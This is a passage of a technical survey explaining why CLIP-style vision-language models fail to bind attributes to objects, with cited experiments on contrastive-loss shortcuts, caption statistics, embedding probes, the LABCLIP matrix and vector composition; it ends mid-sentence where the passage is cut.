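- To read a clock face, a model has to measure the angles of two hands and tell the short one from the long one. CLIP's scores barely distinguish left from right, so it would be surprising if they distinguished a quarter past three from a quarter to three. The hands are also small. In a photograph 480 pixels high, a clock 60 pixels wide shrinks to 28 pixels when CLIP reduces the picture to a height of 224, which is less than the width of one patch in ViT-B/32.
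- A digital display is a reading task. The Stroop results show that CLIP can read large colour words, which it has probably met often. A string such as "10:25" is much rarer, and nothing here shows that CLIP can tell it from "10:52".
- The time of day affects the light in the whole picture, so CLIP should do best here, at least for day and night. Morning and evening often look the same even to people.

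Web captions often contain times and dates, but these usually refer to an event or to when the picture was taken, and seldom to a clock in the picture. The "temporal" test by Kamath and colleagues measures whether a model can tell if a picture shows the moment before or after an event, not whether it can match a clock to a stated time. OpenCLIP models scored between 52% and 59% on it, where chance is 50%.

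For questions about brands, Ahmadi and Agrawal's true captions averaged 0.458 and the wrong ones 0.440. That gap is only about a sixth of the gap for animals, and here too the true and wrong captions were scored against different pictures. Their other comparison used the same picture for both, and true answers scored slightly higher on average than plausible wrong ones. But it pools questions about colour, number, time and brand, so the result for brands alone could be better or worse.

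A brand can appear as a logo or as a written name. CLIP might learn to recognise a logo's shape as it recognises objects, if enough captions name the brand. But many logos are tiny, and CLIP did very badly on the Winoground items that depend on something small. A written name is text, which CLIP's picture vector represents strongly when the letters are large. If a photograph shows a laptop with a legible brand name, the name would clearly raise the score of a caption with the right brand. Without the name, CLIP would have to rely on the laptop's design.

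Printed names can also lead a scorer to the wrong brand. In a photograph of a Pepsi can in front of a Coca-Cola poster, both names are visible, and a scorer that doesn't bind names to objects could easily give "a can of Coca-Cola" the higher score. This would be the same failure as with the trousers and the red car, except that the misleading detail is printed text. A direct test would change only the lettering on the can, the poster or both.

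## Why does contrastive training not correct this?

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and some of the texts must have stated which thing was red or who was chasing whom. Its text encoder can also take word order into account. The usual explanation for why CLIP learned so little about these relationships is that the contrastive loss rarely rewards learning them.

### The shortcut

The loss compares a true caption only with the other captions in the same batch. Suppose the photograph of the red car and the blue dog shares a batch with 32,767 random web captions about wedding cakes, phone cases and football teams. Some of them mention a car and some mention a dog, but hardly any mention both, let alone with the same two colours. A model that recognises the words can therefore pick out the right caption without knowing which thing is red. If the true caption scores 0.30 and the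 others score 0.15, the loss on that picture is only about 0.01.

If the batch also contained "a blue car and a red dog", a bag-of-words scorer would give that caption 0.30 as well. The true caption's share would drop to just under 50%, and the loss would jump to about 0.70. Training would then push the two scores apart, and lowering the swapped caption's score by only 0.05 would bring the true caption's share back to 98%. But random batches almost never include a swapped caption like this, so they almost never require this small correction.

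Yuksekgonul and colleagues call this word-only strategy a shortcut. Web datasets cover as many subjects as possible, so they contain few groups of images whose captions arrange similar words differently.

The argument also covers half-truths, because a random batch seldom contains the true caption with one false detail added. It applies less well to substitutions, because a batch of 32,768 may easily contain both "a brown dog" and "a black dog", so the loss rewards colour when a caption mentions it. The explanation for missed colours also depends on what captions usually mention.

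### Retrieval with scrambled captions

Contrastive training is a retrieval task, so if words alone are enough for retrieval, they should also be enough for a low loss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on 5,000 COCO pictures and 1,000 Flickr30k pictures. They shuffled the words of every caption, or cut every picture into nine equal patches and rearranged them. The table gives CLIP's recall at 1, which is how often the top-ranked result is correct.

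| CLIP's recall at 1 (%) | COCO, finding the caption | COCO, finding the picture | Flickr30k, finding the caption | Flickr30k, finding the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 50.3 | 30.1 | 78.4 | 59.1 |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0 | 24.4 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 20.5 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| Nine patches rearranged | 28.4 | 20.9 | 55.9 | 41.1 |

Even with the words in every caption scrambled, CLIP finds the right COCO picture about once in five tries, compared with once in 5,000 for a random guess.

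The paper describes the losses as marginal for most models, which understates them for CLIP. Shuffling all the words lowered its caption recall by about a third on COCO and a quarter on Flickr30k. But these drops probably overstate how much retrieval depends on arrangement. The text encoder may handle scrambled captions badly just because they are unlike almost anything in its training data, and cutting a picture into nine patches also cuts through the objects. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives keeps the caption grammatical, and it lowered CLIP's recall by about a sixth.

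The experiment shows what a finished model needs for retrieval, but another result in the same paper is closer to showing what training teaches it. As a control for NegCLIP, the researchers trained CLIP further on COCO with the ordinary loss and no specially made wrong captions. Caption recall on COCO rose from 50% to 59%, and accuracy on ARO's attribute test rose slightly, from 62% to 65%. Accuracy on ARO's COCO word-order test fell from 46% to 36%, as we would expect if the loss gives word order little weight.

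### How much the loss rewards binding

Lo quantifies the reward in what the paper calls a throttle theorem. The theorem uses a simplified loss that compares each picture's true caption with only one wrong caption. If the true caption scores higher by *m*, the loss is log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). The scores are already multiplied by the scale, so for CLIP a cosine gap of 0.01 gives *m* = 1.

Take any scorer *S*, including one that binds perfectly. Build a word-only version of it, $\bar S$, by giving every caption the average score of all captions with the same words. The theorem limits how much worse the word-only version can do:

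$$L(\bar S) - L(S) \;\le\; (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\,\log 2 \;+\; e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

Here π is the rate at which training deliberately supplies the swapped caption as the wrong caption, and π_impl is the rate at which a random wrong caption happens to have the same words as the true one. Δ is the smallest gap between the true caption and any caption with different words. *R* is the largest difference between two captions with the same words.

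The proof has two cases. When the wrong caption has the same words, the word-only scorer gives both captions the same score, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The original scorer's loss can't go below zero, so the word-only scorer's loss is at most 0.693 higher on these samples. When the wrong caption has different words, averaging moves each of the two scores by at most *R*. The gap between them is still at least Δ − 2*R*, so the loss is at most *e*^(−(Δ − 2*R*)). Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the bound.

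If one wrong caption in 100,000 has the same words as the true one, the first term is 0.00001 × 0.693, or about 0.000007. Apart from the tail, binding can lower the loss by at most that much. A second theorem covers a scorer that binds exactly backwards and always prefers the swap. Its loss is higher by only π times the average gap between a caption and its swap, give or take similar small terms. If deliberate swaps made up one wrong caption in 100,000 and the average cosine gap were 0.02, or 2 after scaling, backwards binding would raise the loss by 0.00002. This may be why some models score below chance on swaps, since a slight bias from elsewhere could outweigh so small a penalty.

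The tail is small only if CLIP separates captions with different words very well. Suppose same-word captions differ by at most 0.01 in cosine. If every other caption scores at least 0.15 below the true one, the tail is about 0.000002. If the smallest gap is 0.10, the tail is about 0.0003, nearly fifty times the first term. Assuming a large gap is a strong assumption, because it has to hold for every wrong caption that can occur, and web data contains many near-duplicates. Captions were not that well separated in Lo's simulation of six objects and four attributes. The extra loss from ignoring binding still grew linearly with π, and the slope matched the theory once Lo had allowed for the poor separation.

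The restriction to one wrong caption matters even more, and Lo leaves open the case of many wrong captions. By a rough calculation, if one caption in 100,000 has the same words as a given picture's caption, about 28% of pictures have at least one same-word caption in a batch of 32,768. The reward for binding could then be as high as 0.19, which is not negligible. If instead each caption had a single same-word partner among 400 million, only about one picture in 12,000 would have it in its batch, and the reward would be at most about 0.00006. So the argument depends on how rare such captions are in web data. Lo assumes the rate is vanishingly small at that scale, which seems plausible for captions of more than a few words.

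With unlimited capacity, the best possible scorer does bind, which is consistent with the theorem, and Lo separately shows that vectors of CLIP's size have room for binding. It is still unknown which of the nearly equal solutions training reaches. The reward also can't fully explain the failure to bind. In a COCO experiment that Lo reports, raising the swap rate from zero to one increased accuracy on swaps only from 62% to 70%.

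### Why captions favour objects

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) traces CLIP's weakness on attributes to the fact that a picture contains far more than its caption mentions. The image encoder has to produce its vector without seeing the caption, so it does best by representing what captions of such a picture usually mention, which is mostly the main object.

A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that people caption photographs of brown dogs "a dog" 80% of the time and "a brown dog" 20% of the time. Let "dog" and "brown" be two directions at right angles, with "a brown dog" halfway between them. The picture vector with the highest average cosine then has a component of 0.99 along "dog" and only 0.15 along "brown". If every caption mentioned the colour, both components would be 0.71. Replacing "brown" with "green" in the longer caption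 would lower the score by 0.50 in that case, but by only 0.10 with the usual captions. A wrong colour therefore costs about a fifth as much, even though the picture shows the colour equally clearly either way. (The example covers only the part of the loss that pulls true pairs together.)

Word frequency doesn't explain the preference for objects, because Schrodi and colleagues found that attributes appear more often than objects in LAION-2B. They argue that the preference depends on how likely a caption is to mention something when the picture shows it. To test this, they trained five models on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other properties. The captions for each model always mentioned a different property, and each model became biased towards that property. When the captions always named the digit, adding more attributes to them reduced the bias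 towards digits and improved accuracy.

They also trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web pictures, using whole, half or quarter captions. Fuller captions brought the picture and caption vectors closer together, and retrieval was better with whole captions than with half. These results support the general idea on real data, but the direct evidence about object bias comes from the experiments with digits.

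In a comparison of 98 existing models, most were biased towards objects, meaning that sharing an object made two pictures' vectors more alike than sharing an attribute did. But the less biased models were not clearly better at recognising attributes, and models that recognised objects well generally recognised attributes well too. The models differ in size, data and much else, which could hide a real effect of the bias. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that reducing object bias is enough to fix missed colours.

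### Captions that make binding necessary

Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, used similar pictures of digits to test which captions teach binding. Each picture is a three-by-three grid with up to two digits, and a typical caption is "small yellow 7 and large blue 4". They trained small CLIP models from scratch and had them choose between the true caption and one with an attribute swapped between the digits, where chance is 50%. They counted only pictures for which the model recognised that attribute on both digits, so errors can't come from failing to recognise the attribute.

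They varied four properties of the data:

- Binding improved steadily as more pictures contained two objects.
- It also improved as more captions described both objects.
- Mentioning more attributes per object helped up to an average of about 3.5 and then hurt. With very few attributes, a caption seldom gives both objects a colour, so nothing needs binding. With very many, the set of words is already unique within the batch.
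- Salience, the tendency of captions to favour the most eye-catching object, did the most damage. In this test the salient digit sat in the centre and the caption always named it first. Binding got very poor once more than 75% of the pictures had such a digit.

To find realistic values, the researchers labelled 100 pictures from CC12M by hand, and more than 90% had at least one salient object. The "ideal" data in the table has two objects in every picture and caption, 3.5 attributes per object on average, and no salience bias.

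| Binding accuracy (%) | Batch size | Vector length | Colour | Size | Rotation | Thickness | Swelling | Fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic data | 16 | 32 | 50.5 | 54.5 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| Realistic data | 256 | 256 | 54.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Ideal data | 16 | 32 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 92.4 | 90.0 | 66.4 | 61.9 |
| Ideal data | 256 | 256 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

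The same kind of model, trained with the same loss, binds colour at chance level on one dataset and perfectly on another. So neither the dual encoder nor the contrastive loss prevents binding, at least in a world this small.

Colour was easy to recognise, but it was bound poorly to objects in most of the experiments that varied one property at a time. Gurung and colleagues attribute this to colour having seven possible values, more than any other property. "A green 6" already distinguishes a picture from most others in a batch, so the model needs no further detail to match it with its caption. This shortcut is strongest for the most informative words.

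It is doubtful that complete captions would help as much on web data. With ten digits and a handful of attributes, two captions with the same words appear in the same batch fairly often. Real captions draw on tens of thousands of words, so a complete description of a street scene would almost certainly be the only caption in its batch with those words, in any order. Richer web captions could therefore make attributes affect scores more, as Schrodi and colleagues would predict, and still do little for binding. They may also make classification less accurate. *Long Story Short* (2025) reports that DreamLIP, a model pretrained on long captions, classified pictures less accurately than CLIP ViT-B/32 even though DreamLIP has a larger image encoder, possibly because class names look nothing like long captions.

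### Would larger batches or more data help?

The chance of meeting a same-word caption grows in proportion to batch size, but this helps only if the chance is already appreciable, since doubling one in 12,000 gives one in 6,000. In the digit experiments with realistic data and vectors of length 256, going from 16 to 256 pairs per batch raised binding from 52% to 74% for rotation but only from 51% to 55% for colour. With smaller vectors, the larger batch made almost no difference to colour. Same-word captions are far more common among digits than on the web, so this is discouraging for web-scale batches, although such small models can't show the exact effect.

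More data of the same kind doesn't change the rate of same-word captions, but it does give the model more practice at recognising things. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) reports that SigLIP beats CLIP ViT-B/32 by 5 to 14 points on every SugarCrepe subtask about attributes and objects except swapped objects, where it is 1.2 points worse. On replaced relations it gains only 1.3 points. On ARO's relation test, the smaller CLIP scores 52%, the larger CLIP 53% and SigLIP 46%. The models differ in loss, training data and patch size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. Still, the results fit the shortcut argument, which predicts better recognition but no better handling of roles.

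Choosing which data to train on may help more than adding data. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) measured how much a pair's score changed when a made-up word replaced a phrase in its caption, and kept the half of the data whose phrases affected the score most. A model trained on that half scored a modest 1.91 points higher on a test of relations than one trained on all the data.

Web captions rarely state relations. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023) found specific spatial words such as "under" or "left of" in only 0.2% of LAION-2B captions, and their meaning was often unclear. *What's left can't be right* (2023) argues that a model can learn left from right properly only if the same two objects appear in both arrangements within one batch.

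Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated pictures and varied the share of captions that stated a true relation, up to all of them. They then tested whether the models could match a caption such as "a cup to the left of a plate" to the right one of two photographs showing the same objects in opposite arrangements. The models averaged 50.0%, which is chance, and a larger share of relational captions made no difference. Even when every caption stated a true relation, the caption vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

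They then put each example's exact left/right counterpart into its batch. Accuracy was between 47% and 53% over three runs, compared with 40% to 49% without the counterparts. According to the shortcut argument, this should have worked, because the words alone no longer identify the correct caption. The models were trained on fewer than a thousandth as many different pictures as CLIP, so they may not have learned enough to use the contrast. Otherwise, something besides the lack of wrong captions must stop left and right from affecting the score.

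## Is the missing information in the embeddings?

The contrastive loss does little to make CLIP score the correct caption "a red car and a blue dog" above "a blue car and a red dog", but that doesn't establish where the binding is lost. CLIP's embedding vectors may not record which colour belongs to which object, or the image and text vectors may both record it in a form that the cosine similarity between them doesn't capture. Fixing the first problem requires retraining an encoder and recomputing every stored vector, but a small change to the comparison could be enough to fix the second.

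A cosine can ignore information that both vectors contain, as an invented example with vectors of three numbers shows. The first number represents the concepts present. The image encoder uses the second number for their arrangement, and the text encoder uses the third. The photograph of the red car and the blue dog gets (0.8, 0.6, 0), the true caption gets (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the swapped caption gets (0.8, 0, −0.6). Both captions score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 because the image and caption vectors store the arrangement in different positions, so it adds nothing to the score. If we exchange the second and third numbers of the caption vectors, the true caption scores 1.00 and the swapped caption scores 0.28.

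### Reading colours out of each vector

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh tested CLIP's image and text vectors separately, using computer-generated scenes. Their CLEVR scenes show two different solids (cube, sphere or cylinder), each in one of eight colours, with captions like "blue cylinder and red cube". Each scene in a second set, PUG:SPARE, shows two of twelve animals in two of eight colours. The researchers made this set because an older one tied each animal's colour to its side of the picture, so a classifier could have inferred the colour from position.

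They trained linear probes on the frozen vectors of a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, one for each kind of object. For the caption above, for example, the cube probe should output "red". The test scenes contained only pairs of coloured objects that had not appeared together in training, although each coloured object had appeared in other pairs.

| Accuracy on test scenes (%) | Chance | CLEVR | PUG:SPARE |
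|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP chooses between the true caption and its swap | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| Probe names an object's colour from the picture's vector | 12.5 | 96 | 95 |
| Probe names an object's colour from the caption's vector | 12.5 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP's 58% on the CLEVR test scenes is probably luck, because those scenes cover only 19 combinations and CLIP scored 49% on the training scenes. The probes must be using some binding information, because a probe with access only to a CLEVR scene's two colours, and not to which object has which, would score about 56%. It would be right in the one scene in eight where the colours match and in half of the others (1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2).

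As the number of objects in a CLEVR scene rose from two to ten, the accuracy of probes on the image embeddings fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6, while that of probes on the caption embeddings stayed above 0.8. The task also gets stricter as objects are added, because a scene with three cubes counts as right only if the probe names the colours of all three.

The researchers also adapted a search task from the study of human vision. Each picture contains many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contain one red sphere. The red sphere shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres, so only the combination is unusual. A linear classifier on the picture's vector detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. Using CLIP's own score to choose between a caption that mentions the red sphere and one that doesn't was no more accurate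 than chance.

Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the picture's vector records the binding of "red" to "sphere". But a linear classifier could find the red sphere without any binding if the vector held exact counts of each colour and shape. A picture has equal numbers of red things and cubes unless it contains the red sphere, which adds one more red thing. CLIP's vectors seem to represent number too poorly for this explanation to be likely in a scene of 35 objects, but the test can't rule it out.

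### Can a probe find more than the score uses?

A probe is a classifier trained to detect one property, and CLIP's score includes no such classifier. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence vectors can encode linguistic properties even when the model's task doesn't need them.

A control in the CLEVR study shows the same effect. The researchers took randomly initialised encoders with CLIP's design and trained them only to list the colours in a scene. Probes on these bag-of-words encoders identified an object's colour correctly in 66% of cases for pictures and 85% for captions. The researchers stress that these figures are well below CLIP's. But both are also above the 56% that the list of colours alone would allow, so the caption encoder in particular kept a good deal of binding information even though its training didn't reward it.

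Probes can sometimes succeed even on untrained encoders. Uselis and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a probe has to rank both objects in a scene above every absent one. The probe succeeded for 96% of CLIP's picture vectors and 100% of its caption vectors. For encoders with random weights, it still succeeded for 71% and 60%. An untrained network passes on much of its input in scrambled form, and the probe learns to unscramble it. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that CLIP has learned to bind, although it shows that the vectors contain the information. Uselis and colleagues attribute the probes' success to scene vectors being roughly sums of one vector per object.

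Two-object scenes are also an easy test. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, on pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Knowing which colours and shapes are present can still leave uncertainty about which colour goes with which shape, and they measured how much of that uncertainty a probe could remove.

| Vectors and probe | Binding uncertainty removed (%) |
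|---|---|
| Class token, linear probe | 0.8 |
| Class token, quadratic probe | 37.9 |
| Class token, deep network | 42.4 |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 94.1 |

The class token, the single vector that summarises the picture, kept less than half of the binding information in the patch vectors. A linear probe could read almost none of what remained. The quadratic probe did better because it can multiply the vector's numbers with one another. For any one caption, CLIP's similarity score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the picture's vector, so it can use only what a linear probe could read.

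Huang and colleagues found that a CLIP encoder retained slightly more binding than DINOv2 on a similar set (48% against 42%). However, their comparison added the average of the patch vectors to the class token, and CLIP's score doesn't use that average.

### One matrix between the encoders

To find out whether the score could use what the probes had found, Koishigarina and colleagues built LABCLIP. It leaves both encoders unchanged and multiplies the caption's vector *y* by one learned square matrix *A* before comparing it with the picture's vector *x*:

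$$\text{score} = x \cdot (A y)$$

For ViT-L/14 the matrix has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million weights in the whole model. Training starts from the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and uses the contrastive loss with an extra wrong caption for each picture, such as the true caption with its colours swapped. In the three-number example, *A* would be the matrix that swaps the second and third numbers. Picture vectors that are already stored can still be used.

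With the matrix, accuracy at choosing between the true caption and its swapped version rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. Retraining all of CLIP's weights gave 100% on both. Colours in these scenes are arbitrary, so a preference for normal-sounding captions can't explain the gain.

The probes' weights also fit the idea that the two encoders record binding in different directions. On CLEVR, the cosine similarity between the weights of the picture and caption probes was 0.20, and it rose to 0.75 once the matrix had transformed the caption vectors.

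The matrix does not seem to learn a general rule for binding, though. The researchers also trained it on the scenes from *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, where some coloured objects, such as a brown cube, never appear in training. LABCLIP got 1.29% of the test cases right, where chance is 20%, and a fully retrained CLIP got 0.25%. Both had probably learned to prefer the coloured objects they had seen in training. When the researchers reshuffled the scenes so that every coloured object appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3%.

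The gains are smaller on photographs. The next table compares three versions of ViT-B/32. The researchers trained the matrix on COCO captions, with wrong captions made by shuffling nouns and adjectives. NegCLIP used captions of the same kind to train all the weights.

| Accuracy (%) | CLIP | LABCLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63 | 69 | 71 |
| ARO, relations | 63 | 82 | 81 |
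| SugarCrepe, additions | 73 | 81 | 87 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 80 | 82 | 85 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 62 | 74 | 75 |
| ImageNet, naming the main object | 56 | 46 | 53 |

Training one matrix works nearly as well as retraining the whole model on several of these tests. But not all of the gain comes from recovered binding. A version of LABCLIP trained without any wrong captions reached 69% on SugarCrepe's swaps, so more than half of LABCLIP's improvement there came from adapting to COCO captions, which SugarCrepe uses as its true captions. The matrix can also learn to favour some captions whatever the picture shows. CLIP's picture vectors all point partly in the same direction, so moving a caption's vector toward or away from that direction changes its score for every picture. Such a preference helps on ARO, because a text-only model can answer many of its items.

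CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56% to 46%, a loss of nearly a fifth, though the paper describes the drop in single-object classification as slight. A matrix trained on CC3M's web captions lost less accuracy on ImageNet (51%) but also gained less on swaps (68%).

### Rebuilding a caption from its vector

A different experiment suggests that the caption's vector does lose information. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023), Kamath, Hessel and Chang trained a language model, T5, on the CC3M captions to write out a caption given only its CLIP vector. They tested it on 18,100 short prompts that combine nouns at random, such as "a crab lifting a rhino", and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the prompt exactly.

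| Captions rebuilt exactly (%) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | 3.0 | 33.0 |
| an orange cat | 38.2 | 81.8 |
| a cat and a dog | 13.4 | 48.4 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 17.8 | 23.6 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 6.2 | 17.8 |
| two cats and four dogs | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Of all the prompts without numbers or negations, the decoder rebuilt 13.2% from the smaller CLIP's vectors, 28.5% from the larger CLIP's, and 92.9% from those of an encoder that the researchers trained for this purpose. One vector of 1,024 numbers can therefore hold nearly everything in such prompts.

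The low absolute figures don't prove that CLIP's vectors lack the information. The decoder fails even on most prompts as simple as "a cat", where the vector surely records the animal. It often adds a detail, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand", probably because web captions usually do more than name an object. Kamath and colleagues also warn that T5 may be biased toward likely sentences, such as a dog chasing a cat, over unlikely ones. The differences between kinds of prompt are more informative, because the same decoder was used for all of them.

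They then checked whether these losses matter for matching, using 600 pairs of COCO pictures whose captions differ in one word. When the decoder failed to rebuild at least one of a pair's two captions, ViT-L/14 chose the wrong caption for at least one picture in 83% of cases. When the decoder rebuilt both, ViT-L/14 made this mistake in 47%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that rebuilding the text is necessary for good matching but not sufficient. "Necessary" is a little strong, since the model succeeded in 17% of the cases where rebuilding failed. Wording that is rare in web captions could also cause both the rebuilding and the matching failures.

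Kamath and colleagues suggest training text encoders so that a decoder can recover the caption. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) applies this idea by training the text encoder so that a frozen decoder can produce other captions of the same picture.

### Why the two results are compatible

The two studies seem to conflict. Both tested the caption vectors of ViT-L/14, but linear probes recovered the colours in "blue cylinder and red cube" perfectly, while the decoder rebuilt only 24% of prompts like "an orange cat and a brown dog".

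The decoder's task is much harder than the probe's. A probe picks one of eight colours, and CLEVR has only 192 different two-object descriptions, so eight yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any of them. The decoder has to find the right sentence among all possible sentences. The probes also trained on thousands of scenes with captions of exactly the tested form, whereas the decoder trained on web captions, which seldom describe two objects with their colours. A vector can hold enough information to separate a few known alternatives but not enough, or not in a regular enough form, to reconstruct an unfamiliar description. LABCLIP's failure on coloured objects that were not in its training data suggests the same.

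Whether the embeddings contain the missing information also depends on what kind of information it is. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* tested this on captions, each made of five short sentences built from Visual Genome's labels. The researchers trained a linear probe on CLIP's caption vectors to name one colour or one spatial relation in the caption. They then changed that word and counted how often the probe gave the new word as its answer. They compared this probe with one that used only word counts.

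| Points above chance | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's caption vector | 31 | 7 |
| Plain word counts | 33 | 37 |
| CLIP's vectors at the changed word itself | 92 | 93 |

CLIP's caption vector holds nearly as much information about colour words as word counts do, but only a fifth as much about relations. The text encoder represents the relation at the position of the word "on" or "beneath", but most of this information is missing at the end marker, the only position that CLIP keeps. When the caption was just the edited sentence, the vector held about half as much information about relations as word counts do. It held very little information about which object came first, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat". A probe trained to tell the original from the swapped version was right 57% of the time, where chance is 50%, and some of that margin may come from one version being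 more plausible.

Picture vectors show a similar loss for left and right. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compares CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that reads all 576 patch vectors from the same frozen image encoder. The test uses pictures of the same two objects in opposite arrangements, with "left" in one caption and "right" in the other. LLaVA-1.5 chose the correct caption for 97% of pictures and CLIP for 49%, where chance is 50%. A version of LLaVA-1.5 trained on only the class token scored 44%, compared with 85% for a version trained in the same way on the patch vectors.

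The patch vectors therefore contain the arrangement, and the class token either lacks it or holds it in a form that even a language model could not learn to read. LABCLIP's results only partly support this. Training its matrix on colour binding left accuracy on a four-way spatial test at 31%, the same as CLIP's and close to the 25% expected by chance. Training it on half of the spatial test raised accuracy on the other half to 54%, so the single vectors do keep some information about position. Information lost at the pooling step may also explain why Miranda and colleagues improved results so much by matching parts of the caption to regions of the picture, with both encoders frozen.

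## Can a single vector represent which attribute belongs to which object?

CLIP's image and caption vectors contain some information about binding that the score doesn't use. Better training might fix this, but a dual encoder has to fit the whole picture into one vector and the whole caption into another, and perhaps no pair of vectors can produce a score that captures everything it should. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that a model of this kind can't both recognise what is in a picture and bind attributes to objects. But Uselis and colleagues trained small dual encoders that do both. Lo proves that the two abilities are compatible, but also that for one family of encoders binding becomes weaker as descriptions become more deeply nested.

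### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis and colleagues repeated their calculation with one vector per object, such as a red cube, instead of one per concept. Sums of two object vectors account for 92% of the variation among CLIP's caption vectors and 84% among its picture vectors, compared with at most 84% and 71% for sums of concept vectors.

The object vectors can also be used to swap one object for another in a picture's vector. The researchers took the vector of a picture of two coloured solids, subtracted the vector of one solid and added that of another. The result was always closest to the vector of a picture of the intended new scene when the two solids in the original picture had no colour or shape in common, but in only 38% of cases when they shared a colour or a shape.

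Next, they subtracted the concept vectors from each scene's vector and trained new probes on the remainder. Probes for single concepts fell from 100% to 6% for captions and from 94% to 5% for pictures, but probes for whole objects still succeeded for 99% of captions and 85% of pictures. A probe for "red" needs a direction that all red objects share, and the subtraction removed it. The remainder was specific to each combination, so the binding information is in the part of the vector that a sum of concepts leaves out. Object probes on an untrained image encoder also dropped only from 71% to 66% after the subtraction, so the result doesn't show that training put the information there.

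### Why a sum loses the binding and a product can keep it

As an example with invented vectors, let "car" be (1, 1, −1, −1), "dog" (1, −1, 1, −1), "red" (1, 1, 1, −1) and "blue" (1, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying "red" by "car" position by position gives (1, 1, −1, 1).

| How the vector is built | a red car and a blue dog | a blue car and a red dog | Cosine between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all four words | (4, 0, 2, −2) | (4, 0, 2, −2) | 1 |
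| Multiply each colour by its object, then add | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (2, −2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The same, plus the two object words | (4, 2, 0, −2) | (4, −2, 0, −2) | 0.67 |

Adding the word vectors gives both captions the same vector, as in the additive scorer. Multiplying each attribute's vector by its object's vector before adding gives "red car" and "blue car" different vectors, so the captions' totals differ. If the image encoder combines vectors the same way, the true caption scores 1 and the swapped caption scores 0.

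However, products alone can fail to show which objects are in the scene. The vector (2, 2, 0, 0) has an inner product of 0 with both "dog", which is in the scene, and "cat" (−1, 1, 1, −1), which isn't. Adding the object words fixes this: (4, 2, 0, −2) has an inner product of 8 with "car", 4 with "dog" and 0 with "cat". But it also makes the two captions more alike, with a cosine of 0.67. One vector can therefore represent both what is present and what belongs together, but encoding more of one leaves less capacity for the other.

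Lo analyses the same construction with long vectors of random plus and minus ones. With products alone, the true caption's score exceeds its swap's by about 2/*k* for a scene with *k* objects. In simulations with vectors of 4,096 numbers, this margin was 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight. Adding the object words halves the margin.

### Does CLIP have a general rule for joining concepts?

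If CLIP multiplied concepts in a regular way, we could predict its vectors for new combinations from its vectors for familiar ones. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network to predict CLIP's vector for a two-object scene from a list of the colours and shapes in it. Every object in the test scenes paired a colour and shape that the network had not seen together, such as a red cube when it had seen red spheres and blue cubes. The researchers then applied probes trained on CLIP's real vectors to the predicted ones.

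The probes found the right concepts in 97% of the predicted picture vectors and 100% of the predicted caption vectors, but the right objects in only 17% and 21%, respectively. Two other prediction methods did no better, and a formula based on products recovered almost no objects.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP joins concepts differently for each combination, which is close to memorising objects one by one. If so, the image and text encoders share no rule that would keep their vectors aligned on new objects, which would explain why LABCLIP's matrix repaired swaps of familiar coloured objects but failed on unseen ones. But the test may exaggerate how irregular CLIP is, because its scenes use only 24 to 100 different objects, and even a regular rule can be hard to find with so few examples.

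### Small encoders that learn to bind new combinations

To test whether any dual encoder can learn a general rule, the same researchers trained their own on artificial scenes of one or two objects. Each object had two or three properties, with up to 50 possible values each. One encoder processed the scene, and the other processed a query that named either one value or one whole object. Each encoder produced a vector of 512 numbers, the same length as in the smaller CLIP models, and the score was the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The test scenes contained only objects not seen in training.

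The encoders learned to recognise single values early. Binding came later and depended on how many of the possible objects appeared in training:

- With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half of them.
- With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough.
- With 125,000, going from 30% to 40% raised accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect.

The researchers then fitted simple formulas to the vectors of the trained models. For two objects with two properties each, the formula that fitted best was

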